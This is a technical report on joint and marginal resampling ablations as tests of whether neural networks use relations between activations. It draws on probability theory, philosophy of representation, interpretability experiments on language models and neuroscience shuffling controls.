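# Joint and marginal resampling as tests of whether neural networks use relations between activations

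## Single activations and relations between activations

In joint and marginal resampling, an experimenter replaces some of a trained neural network's internal values with values the same network produced on other inputs, and measures how much worse the network performs. Joint resampling takes all the replacement values from one other input, whereas marginal resampling takes each from a different one. Comparing the two helps researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, investigate whether a network relies on its internal values only individually or also on the relations between them.

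A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Attention heads add information from other positions to this list, and feedforward networks add to it using only the numbers already at that position. The model uses the list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

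A unit is whatever an experimenter replaces as one piece. It may be a single neuron, the whole output of an attention head, or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. It may also be a latent of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero on any given input. The readout is the part of the network that computes the output from the chosen units and everything else. An ablation removes the information a unit carries about the current input, and experimenters measure the resulting change in the loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions get worse. Zero ablation sets the unit to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on another input, called the donor input.

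### Marginal and joint distributions

Suppose that someone records two units, A and B, on four equally common inputs.

| Input | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

The marginal distribution of a unit is how often it takes each of its values, regardless of the values of other units. A takes each of its four values a quarter of the time, and B takes the values 1 and 4 equally often. The joint distribution is how often the two units take each combination of values. Here only four combinations occur, each a quarter of the time. If the units were independent, all eight pairings of an A value with a B value would occur equally often, including −2 with 1, which this network never produces. Two units are dependent whenever their joint distribution differs from the product of their marginals.

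Correlation is narrower than dependence because it measures only how well a straight line describes the relation between two units. In the table it is exactly zero, because B falls as A rises towards zero and then climbs again by the same amount. Yet B is the square of A, so A determines B. A researcher who computed only the correlation would conclude that the two units are unrelated. Shuffling the B column would destroy the dependence but leave both marginals unchanged, and marginal resampling does much the same thing inside a running network.

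### Needing values and needing relations

Dependence between activations doesn't determine how the readout uses them. If a readout computes 3A + B, raising A by 1 raises the output by 3 whatever the value of B, so each unit contributes to the output separately. If a readout responds to whether A and B are equal, raising A by 1 can make them equal or unequal, depending on B. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one unit depends on the value of another. A readout might also use other relations, such as whether two units are opposite or close together or, where each unit is a list of numbers, whether one equals the other plus a fixed vector.

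Adding two activations doesn't use a relation between them, although it looks as if it does. In *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2023) describes a circuit in which a third neuron adds the firing rates of two others. The two rates are related in some way, as any two numbers are, but that relation plays no part in a causal description of the circuit. The circuit takes in each rate and outputs their sum.

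Some language models use a relation between activations to predict line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in text of fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line and the width of the lines before it. It needs both because 45 characters nearly fill a line of 50 but leave plenty of room in a line of 80. Certain attention heads combine these two numbers. An attention head matches token positions by a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. These heads first rotate the vector for the character count so that it lines up best with the vector for a slightly larger line width. The dot product is then large when the line is almost full, and the same head works for lines of any width.

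According to the philosopher Fintan Mallory in *Formats of representation in large language models*, a relation between activations can represent something only if some operation acts on that relation, and the dot product in an attention head is such an operation. On this account, recurrent networks, which compress their input into one running vector, lack it. This contrast seems too strict as a rule about which networks can use relations, because a layer that sums several activations and passes the result through a nonlinear function can also respond to their combination without a dot product between them.

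### When a network uses a relation

Philosophers have met the same problem when asking what makes an internal state represent something. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers whether a model trained only on text can represent the world beyond text. One proposal appeals to structural correspondence, a pairing of internal states with external things in which relations among the states match relations among the things. The internal relations are usually between points in activation space, where each axis is one unit in a layer and each point is the layer's activations on one input. Williams cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who gave language models prompts containing colour words and found that words for similar colours were at nearby points. The match with human colour perception was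 modest but statistically significant.

Such correspondences are easy to find. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India under the right mapping. Williams therefore requires that the network exploit the correspondence. This requirement has two parts. The first, causal sensitivity, is that the internal relation makes a difference to later processing. The second, success relevance, is that the network does well at its task because the internal relation matches the external one.

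Williams illustrates a failure of causal sensitivity with an example from Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014). Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and their relative hues happen to mirror some relation among objects in the person's surroundings. It would be odd to conclude that the brain represents that relation by hue, since no process in the brain takes a difference in hue as its input. Success relevance can fail even where causal sensitivity holds. Distances in the activation space of a frog's brain could match distances among asteroids in another galaxy by chance. Even if the frog's brain responded to those internal distances, the asteroids would explain none of the frog's success. Resampling gives evidence about causal sensitivity, because it disturbs relations inside the network and measures the damage. Finding out what those relations correspond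 to outside the network takes other evidence.

Shea's book states the sensitivity condition more exactly, requiring that processing in the system be systematically sensitive to the relation. The same relation between different pairs of units should have the same kind of effect downstream, and where the relation comes in degrees, the effect should vary with the degree. Shea's main case is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. A rat could learn to pull a lever whenever one of these cells fires, which would use only that cell's activity. But place cells also fire in sequence while the rat rests or is about to move, each one setting off the next, and current evidence suggests that the rat plans routes with these sequences. If it finds a short route by picking a short sequence, it uses a relation between cells, though neither this process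 nor the lever pulling uses the colour of the cell bodies.

Intervening on one activation at a time cannot distinguish these two uses. For the two units in the table, changing A alone changes both A's value and its relation to B. If the output changes, either could be the reason. Meng and colleagues' 2022 causal tracing study altered particular activations in a GPT model and followed the effects downstream. Williams remarks that this work did not explore sensitivity to relations between activations.

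Williams finds more promising evidence in Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. Their main experiments used GPT2-Medium, a small language model. When the model answered a question about the capital of Poland, the residual stream at one layer pointed to "Poland", and after a feedforward network added its output vector, it pointed to "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues saved that one vector. They then gave the model meaningless repeating text such as "table mug free China", which it would normally continue with "China", and replaced the feedforward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector. On average, the correct capital rose from about tenth to about third in the model's ranking of next tokens, and it ranked first in 21.3% of cases. The intervention had no real effect in about 37% of cases, compared with 20% for US states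 and their capitals and 4% for a similar vector that capitalises words. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, especially countries that its training text seldom mentioned.

Williams reports the 37% and takes it as a sign that the mechanism is complex and needs more study. The positive argument also assumes that the model computes the offset from "France" to "Paris" and applies it to "Poland", a step Williams calls speculative. A network that did this would be sensitive to a relation between two vectors. Merullo and colleagues showed what happens when a fixed vector enters the residual stream, but their experiment did not test whether any part of GPT2-Medium computes the offset between two vectors. Attention might do it, or a feedforward network after attention, and Williams leaves this to future experiments. The answer may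 also differ between relations, so a network sensitive to certain offsets need not be sensitive to distance in general.

Experiments in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) support this caution. The researchers asked language models to complete sentences such as one in which a conference runs from January to March, "the same time as" from May to a missing month. They ran every combination of the three months and split the activation at the last token into what each month contributes alone, what each pair adds to that, and what all three add together. A pair's part is an interaction between two months. The parts for the three pairs had similar geometry, each organised by the difference between its two months, but removing them had very different effects. In the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B, removing the part for the first and second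 months around layers 15 to 17 sharply lowered accuracy, while removing the part for either of the other pairs hardly changed it at any layer. Those other two relations are about as close as a real network comes to the hue of neurons, because they are present in the activation but the model's answer hardly depends on them.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap for the relation between a concept and its parent category. A linear map could recover the parent from the activations in all four models tested, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the directions that encoded the relation had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

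### Relations within one input and across inputs

In the line-break example, the character count and the line width are both present in Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations while it processes a single text, and an attention head can compare them. In the colour example, the points for "violet" and "turquoise" come from separate runs of a model on separate prompts. Each run produces only one of the two points, and a researcher finds the distance between them by comparing the runs.

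Shea's 2023 article makes the same distinction using honeybees and maps. After finding nectar, a bee dances in the hive, and more waggles mean a greater distance. Similar dances therefore stand for similar distances, but on the standard description no bee compares two dances, and the relation between them doesn't affect where any bee flies. A map shows its points together, and the user reads the distance between them. Shea calls a family of signals like the dances "organized" and keeps the term "structural representation" for cases like the map. Organization is still useful. The adding neuron can add because higher firing rates consistently stand for larger numbers, although no neuron compares one rate with the rate it might have had.

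Resampling can break relations between activations within one input. Marginal resampling combines values that the network produced on different inputs, so it may pair a character count from one text with a line width from another. Relations across inputs are harder to break this way. If an experimenter replaces a whole layer's activations with those from one donor input, the network moves from one of its usual points in activation space to another, and the distances among those points stay the same. Replacing each unit's activation with one from its own donor creates points that no ordinary input would produce, because it doesn't preserve the joint distribution that determines where the usual points lie. A rise in loss would then be evidence that the combination of values mattered on that run, but it would not show that the network uses the distance between "violet" and "turquoise".

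In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations through a model's activation space and measured how the outputs changed. They found that the distance between two points on the activation manifold, the curved surface on which the model's activations lie, aligns with the distance between the output distributions that the points produce. This links the geometry to behaviour, but it does not show that the network compares activations. A readout that maps nearby points to similar outputs would give the same result while processing one point at a time.

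## How joint and marginal resampling are done

Both procedures start from a table of recorded activations, with one row for each input and one column for each unit. The experimenter runs the network on n ordinary inputs and saves the values of the chosen units each time. X[i, j] is then the value of unit j on input i. Joint resampling proceeds as follows:

1. Draw one random permutation π, a reordering of the n rows.
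2. Run the network on input i and overwrite every chosen unit j with X[π(i), j], its value on the donor input π(i).
3. Let the rest of the network compute an output, and record the loss.
4. Do this for every input, average the losses, and repeat with new permutations.

Marginal resampling follows the same procedure, except that the experimenter draws a separate permutation πⱼ for each column and overwrites unit j with X[πⱼ(i), j]. Both designs only reorder the values within each column, so each unit keeps its exact marginal distribution.

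Suppose two units, A and B, take the values (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) on four inputs. The table shows one possible draw of each kind. In the joint draw, the donors for inputs 1 to 4 are inputs 2, 3, 4 and 1. In the marginal draw, A has the same donors, but B's donors are inputs 3, 1, 4 and 2.

| Input | Recorded pair | Joint resampling | Marginal resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
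| 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Joint resampling can produce only the four matched pairs, whatever the permutation. Marginal resampling gave input 3 a matched pair because A and B happened to come from the same donor. Over many draws, it produces all 16 pairings of an A value with a B value equally often. In 12 of them, A and B differ, which never happened on the recorded inputs. Such off-distribution combinations can disrupt a network even if it doesn't use the relation between A and B.

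### Total correlation

Total correlation measures how much dependence there is among a set of units. It builds on entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. A unit with four equally common values has an entropy of 2 bits. The total correlation of k units is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of their combinations:

TC = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₖ) − H(X₁, …, Xₖ)

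In the example, A and B each have an entropy of 2 bits. Their recorded pairs also have an entropy of 2 bits, because only four pairs occur, so the total correlation is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. Joint resampling preserves the total correlation, while marginal resampling reduces it to zero by making all 16 possible pairs equally common, which raises the entropy of the pairs to 4 bits. In the earlier example where B was the square of A, the total correlation is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit, even though the ordinary correlation is zero.

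Schneidman, Still and colleagues call the same quantity multi-information in *Network information and connected correlations*. They also write it as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case how far the true joint distribution is from the product of the marginals. Each matched pair in the example has probability 1/4 but would have probability 1/16 if the units were independent, and log₂ of the ratio between them is again 2 bits.

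Of all the joint distributions with given marginals, the product of the marginals has the highest entropy. To see why, take any joint distribution q with those marginals. The separate entropies are the same for every such q, so the entropy of q is a fixed sum minus its total correlation. Total correlation cannot be negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x,

−TC = Σ q ln(p₁…pₖ / q) ≤ Σ (p₁…pₖ − q) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

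in natural-log units, where the sums run over the combinations that occur under q. Equality holds only when q is the product itself. Marginal resampling therefore draws from the least structured distribution that the marginals allow, and causal scrubbing, a method of testing explanations of networks by resampling, has a related maximum-entropy theorem.

Total correlation also includes dependences that don't appear in any pair of units. Schneidman and colleagues give an example with two random binary variables and a third that equals 1 when exactly one of them does. Any two of the three are independent, yet the total correlation of all three is 1 bit. Marginal resampling would remove that bit, even though checking the units in pairs would reveal no dependence. Schneidman and colleagues split total correlation into parts that come from pairs, triples and larger groups, and marginal resampling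 removes all of these parts. Removing only the part from triples would require the maximum-entropy distribution that preserves every pair's distribution, and there is no simple formula for it.

### Which dependences each design cuts

Replacing activations also breaks the chosen units' dependence on the rest of the network, whose activations still come from the current input, and on the correct answer for that input. In two conditional designs in the table, every donor has the same class label as the current input.

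| Design | Within the set | Between the set and the rest of the network | Between the set and the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Kept | Cut | Cut |
| Marginal | Cut | Cut | Cut |
| Joint, within a class | Kept | Cut, except what the class accounts for | Kept, if the class is the answer |
| Marginal, within a class | Cut, except what the class accounts for | Cut, except what the class accounts for | Kept for each unit separately |

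Any of the three cuts could cause a high loss under marginal resampling, so a high loss alone is weak evidence about relations within the set. The choice of set also determines which column of the table a relation falls under. In the line-break example, if the set contains both the character count and the line width, joint resampling imports a matching pair from another text, so the comparison still works but gives the answer for that text. If the set contains only the character count, joint resampling pairs an imported count with the current width and breaks the relation.

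Jointly resampling a complete layer removes all information about the current input, so it amounts to running the network on the donor input. In a transformer, a complete layer means the whole residual stream at every token position, since all later computation depends on the input only through those numbers. Replacing only a layer's feedforward outputs is not enough, because the residual stream carries earlier information past them. After jointly resampling a complete layer, the experimenter should score the output against the donor's answer, which gives the network's ordinary loss. Scoring it against the current input's answer would mostly measure how often two random inputs have the same answer.

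Marginal resampling of a complete layer combines values from different donors, so the result has no obvious correct answer. If the network in the example adds A and B, its correct outputs are 0, 2, 4 and 6, but resampling can produce the pair (1, 2), which sums to 3. When classes are defined by the correct answer, drawing all the donors from one class solves the problem because they share the same answer.

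Another solution is to measure which input the output follows. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, using a 48-layer Mamba language model, which is recurrent. Each prompt names three friends and then says that two of them gave something to someone, and the model should supply the third name. They replaced the input to one layer at one token position with its value on a donor prompt, which had different names. They scored the result on a scale where 0 means the model behaves as it does on the original prompt and 1 means it behaves as it does on the donor prompt. Replacements at layers 0 and 39 moved the score most.

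### What ordinary resampling ablation preserves

Resampling ablation takes values from other inputs, but in its usual form it is joint resampling and keeps the relations among those values. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used it to test three published circuits, parts of a network that researchers had proposed as the mechanism for a particular task. They ran a model on one prompt and replaced every value carried by connections outside the circuit with the corresponding value from a single donor prompt, so the replacement values kept the relations they have on an ordinary prompt.

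This can be enough for the donor to determine the output. One circuit's task was to predict the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. In seven of the ten cases where the circuit's output differed most from the full model's, the donor was the same function definition, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", which did not appear in the current prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso concluded that parts of the model outside the circuit play a strong role in the task.

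Giving each attention head its own donor would break the relations between heads but not those among the numbers in a single head's output. To test the latter, an experimenter has to treat each number, or each direction in the output, as a separate unit.

### Blocks, classes and token positions

Block resampling lies between joint and marginal resampling. The experimenter divides the units into blocks, such as the heads in each layer, and draws one permutation for all the units in each block. Joint resampling is the case with a single block, and marginal resampling is the case with one unit per block. Block resampling preserves dependence within blocks and removes dependence between them. The total correlation among all units equals the sum of the total correlations within blocks plus the total correlation between blocks, and block resampling removes only the between-block term.

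An experimenter can also vary how much dependence to remove. In *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, researchers picked two patterns of simulated neural activity at random and swapped one neuron's value between them. They repeated this with other neurons and patterns until the population reached a chosen level of correlation. The swaps left each neuron's mean and variance unchanged.

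Conditional resampling permutes rows only within groups of inputs that share a property. If inputs 1 and 2 in the example belong to a "low" class and inputs 3 and 4 to a "high" class, marginal resampling within each class produces eight pairs, including (0, 1) and (3, 2) but not (0, 3). Their entropy is 3 bits, which leaves a total correlation of 1 bit. The class accounts for this remaining dependence, since both units are low in one class and high in the other.

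Marginal resampling can destroy the information that units jointly carry about the class, even when every donor comes from the correct class. Suppose the answer is "yes" when two binary units differ and "no" when they match, and neither unit alone predicts the answer. Marginal resampling within the "yes" class then produces matching pairs as often as differing ones, so the resampled pairs no longer carry any information about the answer.

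The choice of donors can impose an unstated condition on resampling. In the original dataset for a sentence-completion task that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso studied, the donor sentence differed from the current one only in its names, so resampling could not test whether the circuit handled the place and the object correctly. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead mixed all the prompts with all the donors. Many of the circuit's worst failures then involved a romantic object, such as a necklace or a kiss. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note a similar limit in their own work, where information that moves between tokens in the same way on both prompts survives the replacement.

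For language models, the experimenter must also decide what counts as a row. If a row is a whole text, joint resampling takes the activations at every position from one donor text and keeps the relations between positions. If a row is a single token, each position has its own donor, which keeps the relations between units at the same position but breaks those between positions. It often makes sense to take each donor token from the same position as the token it replaces, because activations vary with position. This is easier with prompts built from a template. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso restricted their position-by-position test to three templates in which the names occupy the same positions.

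The choice of donors can change the result greatly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same model from different random starting points. They ranked the latents in each by how much the loss rose after ablation, then measured how many of the top 50 had a close match in another training run. They resampled one latent at a time under three rules:

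| Rule for replacing a latent's value | Top 50 with a match, GPT-2 | Top 50 with a match, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from all its values, including zeros | 4% | 0% |
| Leave zeros alone, and replace positive values with other positive values | 83% | 27.5% |
| The same, with donors from a similar token position | 87% | 42.5% |

For comparison, about 47% of all the latents in the GPT-2 autoencoders had a match. Leaving zeros unchanged preserves the relation between the current input and whether the latent is active. In GPT-2, preserving this relation alone changed the most important latents from nearly all unmatched to mostly matched.

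Delisle and Tan call the rule that draws from all values "marginal". They resampled one latent at a time, so this removed the latent's dependence on everything else, but there was no dependence within a set to remove. "Marginal" has other meanings in feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its input features. A "marginal contribution" is the change in output when one feature joins a group of others. Some attribution methods also draw the missing features from their "marginal distribution", ignoring the values of the features still present. These methods usually take all the missing features from one background example, which this report calls joint resampling.

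### Later layers, draws and chance correlations

After replacing the units, the experimenter usually lets every later layer recompute its activations, so the loss includes indirect effects. The experimenter can instead change the input to only one later component. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did this by copying the residual stream before altering a layer's input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used the fact that the residual stream is a sum, subtracting a component's current contribution from the input of one later component and adding the donor's contribution.

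Sets that span several layers need more care. If a set contains units in layers 5 and 8, the experimenter overwrites the layer 8 units regardless of what layers 6 and 7 compute. Under joint resampling, the new values in layers 5 and 8 come from the same undisturbed run, so they are consistent with each other. The activations in layers 6 and 7 are computed from a mixture of the donor and the current input, so they may be consistent with neither.

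The number of draws depends on where the variation lies. With n inputs and m independent draws for each, the variance of the average loss is

σ²(inputs)/n + σ²(draws)/(nm)

where σ²(inputs) is the variance between inputs and σ²(draws) is the variance between draws on the same input. More draws reduce only the second term, so beyond some point it is better to add inputs. Delisle and Tan used 16 draws for each latent. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 donors to make a million pairs, but pairs that share a prompt or a donor are not independent. In calculating their statistical guarantees, they treated the million pairs as only 1,000 independent samples.

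Estimating an average takes fewer samples than finding the worst case. For the sentence-completion circuit, the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model had a mean of 5.15 and a standard deviation of 1.70, so a hundred independent pairs would estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.17. The largest divergence among the million pairs was 14.64, and a sample of a hundred would very likely contain no divergence close to that. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to exceed the true 99th percentile with 95% probability.

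An experimenter who compares two conditions, such as two layers or two networks, should usually use the same permutations in both. The variance of the difference is Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b), and shared permutations tend to reduce it by making the covariance positive, because a donor that is unusually disruptive in one condition is often disruptive in the other. An experimenter comparing joint with marginal resampling can give one unit the same donor in both, so that only the other units' donors change. The experimenter should repeat the whole comparison with fresh permutations, in case the result depends on one unlucky draw.

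A single marginal draw doesn't remove every correlation from the table. After random permutation, the correlation between two columns averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.1 for 101 inputs. With 100 units, about a dozen of the 4,950 pairs would have a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 by chance. The network processes one row at a time, and the donors in each row are independent of one another, so these chance correlations only make the average loss for that draw less precise. Averaging over many draws removes their effect.

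Two separate permutations also give both units the same donor on an average of one row, regardless of the number of rows. This hardly matters with 1,000 inputs, but in a class with only two members, two units share a donor half the time. One way to prevent this is to put the rows in random order and shift each column by a different number of rows. However, forbidding shared donors makes the units noticeably dependent in small samples. In the four-input example, only the 12 mismatched pairs remain, and their total correlation is about 0.42 bits because knowing A now rules out one value of B. With 1,000 inputs that all have different values, the total correlation is 0.0014 bits.

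### Shuffling in neuroscience

Neuroscientists used such methods on brain recordings long before anyone applied them to language models. Perkel, Gerstein and Moore (1967), in *Neuronal Spike Trains and Stochastic Point Processes*, showed how to test whether two neurons fire independently and, if they don't, how to find the source of the dependence. Two neurons may be active together because both respond to the same stimulus (signal correlation). Their activity may also vary together from one presentation of that stimulus to the next (noise correlation).

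To separate noise correlation from signal correlation, researchers present each stimulus many times and then shuffle the trials, independently for each neuron, among presentations of the same stimulus. This is marginal resampling within a class, and it removes noise correlation but keeps signal correlation. Some researchers use a fixed shift instead of a random shuffle. *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon* paired each trial of one neuron with the next trial of the other, and the last trial with the first, so no two paired responses came from the same trial.

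*Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making* uses two controls similar to the two resampling designs. The researchers recorded groups of neurons in the taste cortex of mice. In one control, they shifted each neuron's activity in time by its own random amount, wrapping the end of the trial round to the beginning. This kept each neuron's rhythm but changed which neurons were active together. In the other, they cut each trial into 5-millisecond slices and shuffled the order of whole slices, which kept the neurons' joint activity but destroyed each neuron's rhythm.

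Shuffling can also supply a baseline for a statistical analysis, in which no network processes the shuffled values. In *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, Carcamo and Lynn (2026) fitted models to 146 recordings of mouse neurons and found that all of them lay close to a critical point, where small changes in a model's parameters greatly change its activity. When they shuffled each neuron's activity, the fitted models were no longer critical. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched neurons with similar activity across separately trained artificial networks. The number of matches grew steadily with model size, but this trend disappeared when they permuted the inputs so that the two networks' activations no longer lined up.

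A decoder is a program that estimates the stimulus from neural activity. When neuroscientists pass shuffled activity to a decoder, the result depends on which data they used to fit the decoder. In *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015) distinguish two common procedures, shown in the first two rows below. Marginal resampling in a trained network corresponds to the last row.

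| Decoder fitted to | Tested on | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data | Shuffled data | How much information the neurons would carry without the correlations |
| Shuffled data | Original data | How much information a decoder can extract while ignoring the correlations |
| Original data | Shuffled data | How much an existing decoder's performance changes without the correlations |

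Shuffling can increase the error of a fixed readout more than that of a decoder fitted to the shuffled data. Suppose that unit A equals a signal plus noise with variance σ², and unit B equals the same noise. A readout that computes A − B recovers the signal perfectly. Shuffling within each signal value makes the noise in A and B independent. The fixed readout still subtracts B, so its error variance rises to 2σ². A decoder fitted to the shuffled data would ignore B, which no longer carries information about the noise in A, and its error variance would be only σ².

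*Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* uses a fixed readout of this kind. It fits filters that reconstruct an image from the activity of cells in the retina, then applies them to both intact and shuffled responses. According to the paper, shuffling could make the reconstruction worse by removing correlations in the original data that the filters use, or better by removing shared noise, which can create false structure in the image.

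Shuffling can also improve a refitted decoder, but the effect depends on how the decoder combines the neurons' responses. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* reports that shuffling improved performance by an average of 44% for a decoder that simply pooled the responses, because this removed noise the neurons shared. For a decoder that weighted the neurons optimally, shuffling had no systematic effect, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting.

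The effect of shuffling also depends on the number of neurons. In *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, Averbeck, Latham and Pouget describe a model in which no two neurons have a correlation above 0.1. Shuffling changes the information in a pair of neurons by less than 1%, but with a few thousand neurons, the shuffled population carries almost 25 times as much information as the original. Their calculation is for the best possible decoder rather than a fixed one. Still, it is a reason not to rely on testing two units at a time, because dependences too weak to notice in any pair can have a large effect across a layer.

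## What zero and mean ablation reveal about relations

Zero and mean ablation give a unit the same value on every input, which removes both its own variation and its covariation with other units. A relation between ablated units can still hold, however. If two units are always equal, setting both to zero keeps them equal. What these ablations reveal about a relation therefore depends on the constants used and on how the readout responds to them.

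### Two worked examples

In the first example, units a and b are always equal, and both are 0 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half. The readout computes 1 − relu(a − b) − relu(b − a), where relu(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The two relu terms add up to the distance between a and b, so the output is 1 when the units match and 0 when one is 0 and the other is 1. In the second example, the units are again always equal, but they take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and the readout multiplies them. Both networks output 1 on every ordinary input.

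| Intervention on both units | Equal bits: values of (a, b) | Output | Equal signs: values of (a, b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Mean ablation | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Joint resampling | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Marginal resampling | All four pairs of bits | 0.5 on average | All four pairs of signs | 0 on average |

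A researcher who tried only zero and mean ablation on the first network would conclude that it doesn't need the two units. Only marginal resampling produces the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), and these lower the average output to 0.5.

In the second network, zero and mean ablation lower the output but don't show why, since a readout that copied a would also output 0 after mean ablation. Under joint resampling, the product stays at 1 because the imported signs still match each other, but the copying readout would give the wrong sign half the time.

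Zero and mean ablation can also give different results. In the earlier example where B was the square of A, suppose the network's error is the distance between B and A². Zero ablation causes no error, because 0 is the square of 0. The means of A and B are 0 and 2.5, so mean ablation causes an error of 2.5. This is more than the average error of 1.5 under marginal resampling, while joint resampling causes none. The means are sure to satisfy a relation only if it is a straight line. If B always equals cA + d, the means satisfy the same equation, but two zeros satisfy it only when d is 0.

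Replacing units with constants reveals more when the units are ablated separately as well as together. When both bits in the first example are 1, zeroing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, but zeroing both leaves it at 1. If the units' contributions simply added, zeroing both would lower the output by the sum of the two separate drops. The mismatch is evidence that the units interact in the readout. However, a full analysis of k units requires ablating each of their 2ᵏ subsets. It describes how the readout behaves around the chosen constants, but doesn't measure how much the network's performance depends on the way the units normally vary together.

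### When mean ablation and marginal resampling agree

In the second example, mean ablation and marginal resampling gave the same average output. This happens whenever the readout is affine in each unit separately, meaning that with everything else fixed, the output is a constant times the unit's value, plus another constant. The product ab is affine in each unit because, with one fixed, it is a constant multiple of the other.

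To prove the rule, fix the current input, and with it everything outside the resampled set. Let X₁, …, Xₖ be the replacement values, with means μ₁, …, μₖ. Under marginal resampling these values are independent of one another and of the current input. Since the readout f is affine in the first unit,

f(X₁, …, Xₖ) = α(X₂, …, Xₖ) X₁ + β(X₂, …, Xₖ)

for some functions α and β of the other units. X₁ is independent of α, so the average of their product is the average of α times μ₁. Therefore

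E f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₖ) = E f(μ₁, X₂, …, Xₖ)

and the same step replaces X₂ with μ₂, then X₃ with μ₃, until

E f(X₁, …, Xₖ) = f(μ₁, …, μₖ)

The right-hand side is the output under mean ablation. The proof also works when each unit is a list of numbers, but it doesn't cover joint resampling, because values from one donor need not be independent. If the readout is affine in all the units taken together, as 3A + B is, joint resampling also gives the same average output, but such a readout doesn't use a relation between the units.

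The rule fails in the first example because relu has a kink. On bits, the readout 1 − a − b + 2ab gives the same outputs as the original, and it is affine in each unit. Marginal resampling lowers the average output of both readouts to 0.5, but mean ablation gives 0.5 for the new readout and 1 for the original. The difference comes entirely from the readouts' outputs at 0.5, a value neither unit ever takes. A researcher using mean ablation could therefore reach different conclusions about two networks that behave identically on every combination of bits.

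Equal average outputs don't imply equal losses either. Suppose the loss in the second example is the squared distance from the correct output of 1. Under mean ablation, the network always outputs 0, so the loss is 1. Under marginal resampling, it outputs 1 or −1, with losses of 0 and 4, which average 2. The extra loss of 1 is the variance of the output across donors.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in an appendix to *The Hydra Effect* that mean ablation uses the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of different activations. Mean ablation needs one run of the network per input, while resampling needs many. When McGrath and colleagues replaced layer outputs in a 7-billion-parameter language model with values from 15 other prompts, the effect varied substantially from one donor prompt to the next. Mean ablation still gives the same average output as resampling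 where the affine rule applies, as it does in parts of a transformer. The dot product in an attention head is affine in each of the two vectors it compares, so averaging each vector gives the same score as averaging the scores obtained when the two vectors come from separate donors. The head then passes its scores through a softmax, a nonlinear function that turns them into weights adding up to 1, after which the two methods can give different results.

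### Objections to zero and mean ablation

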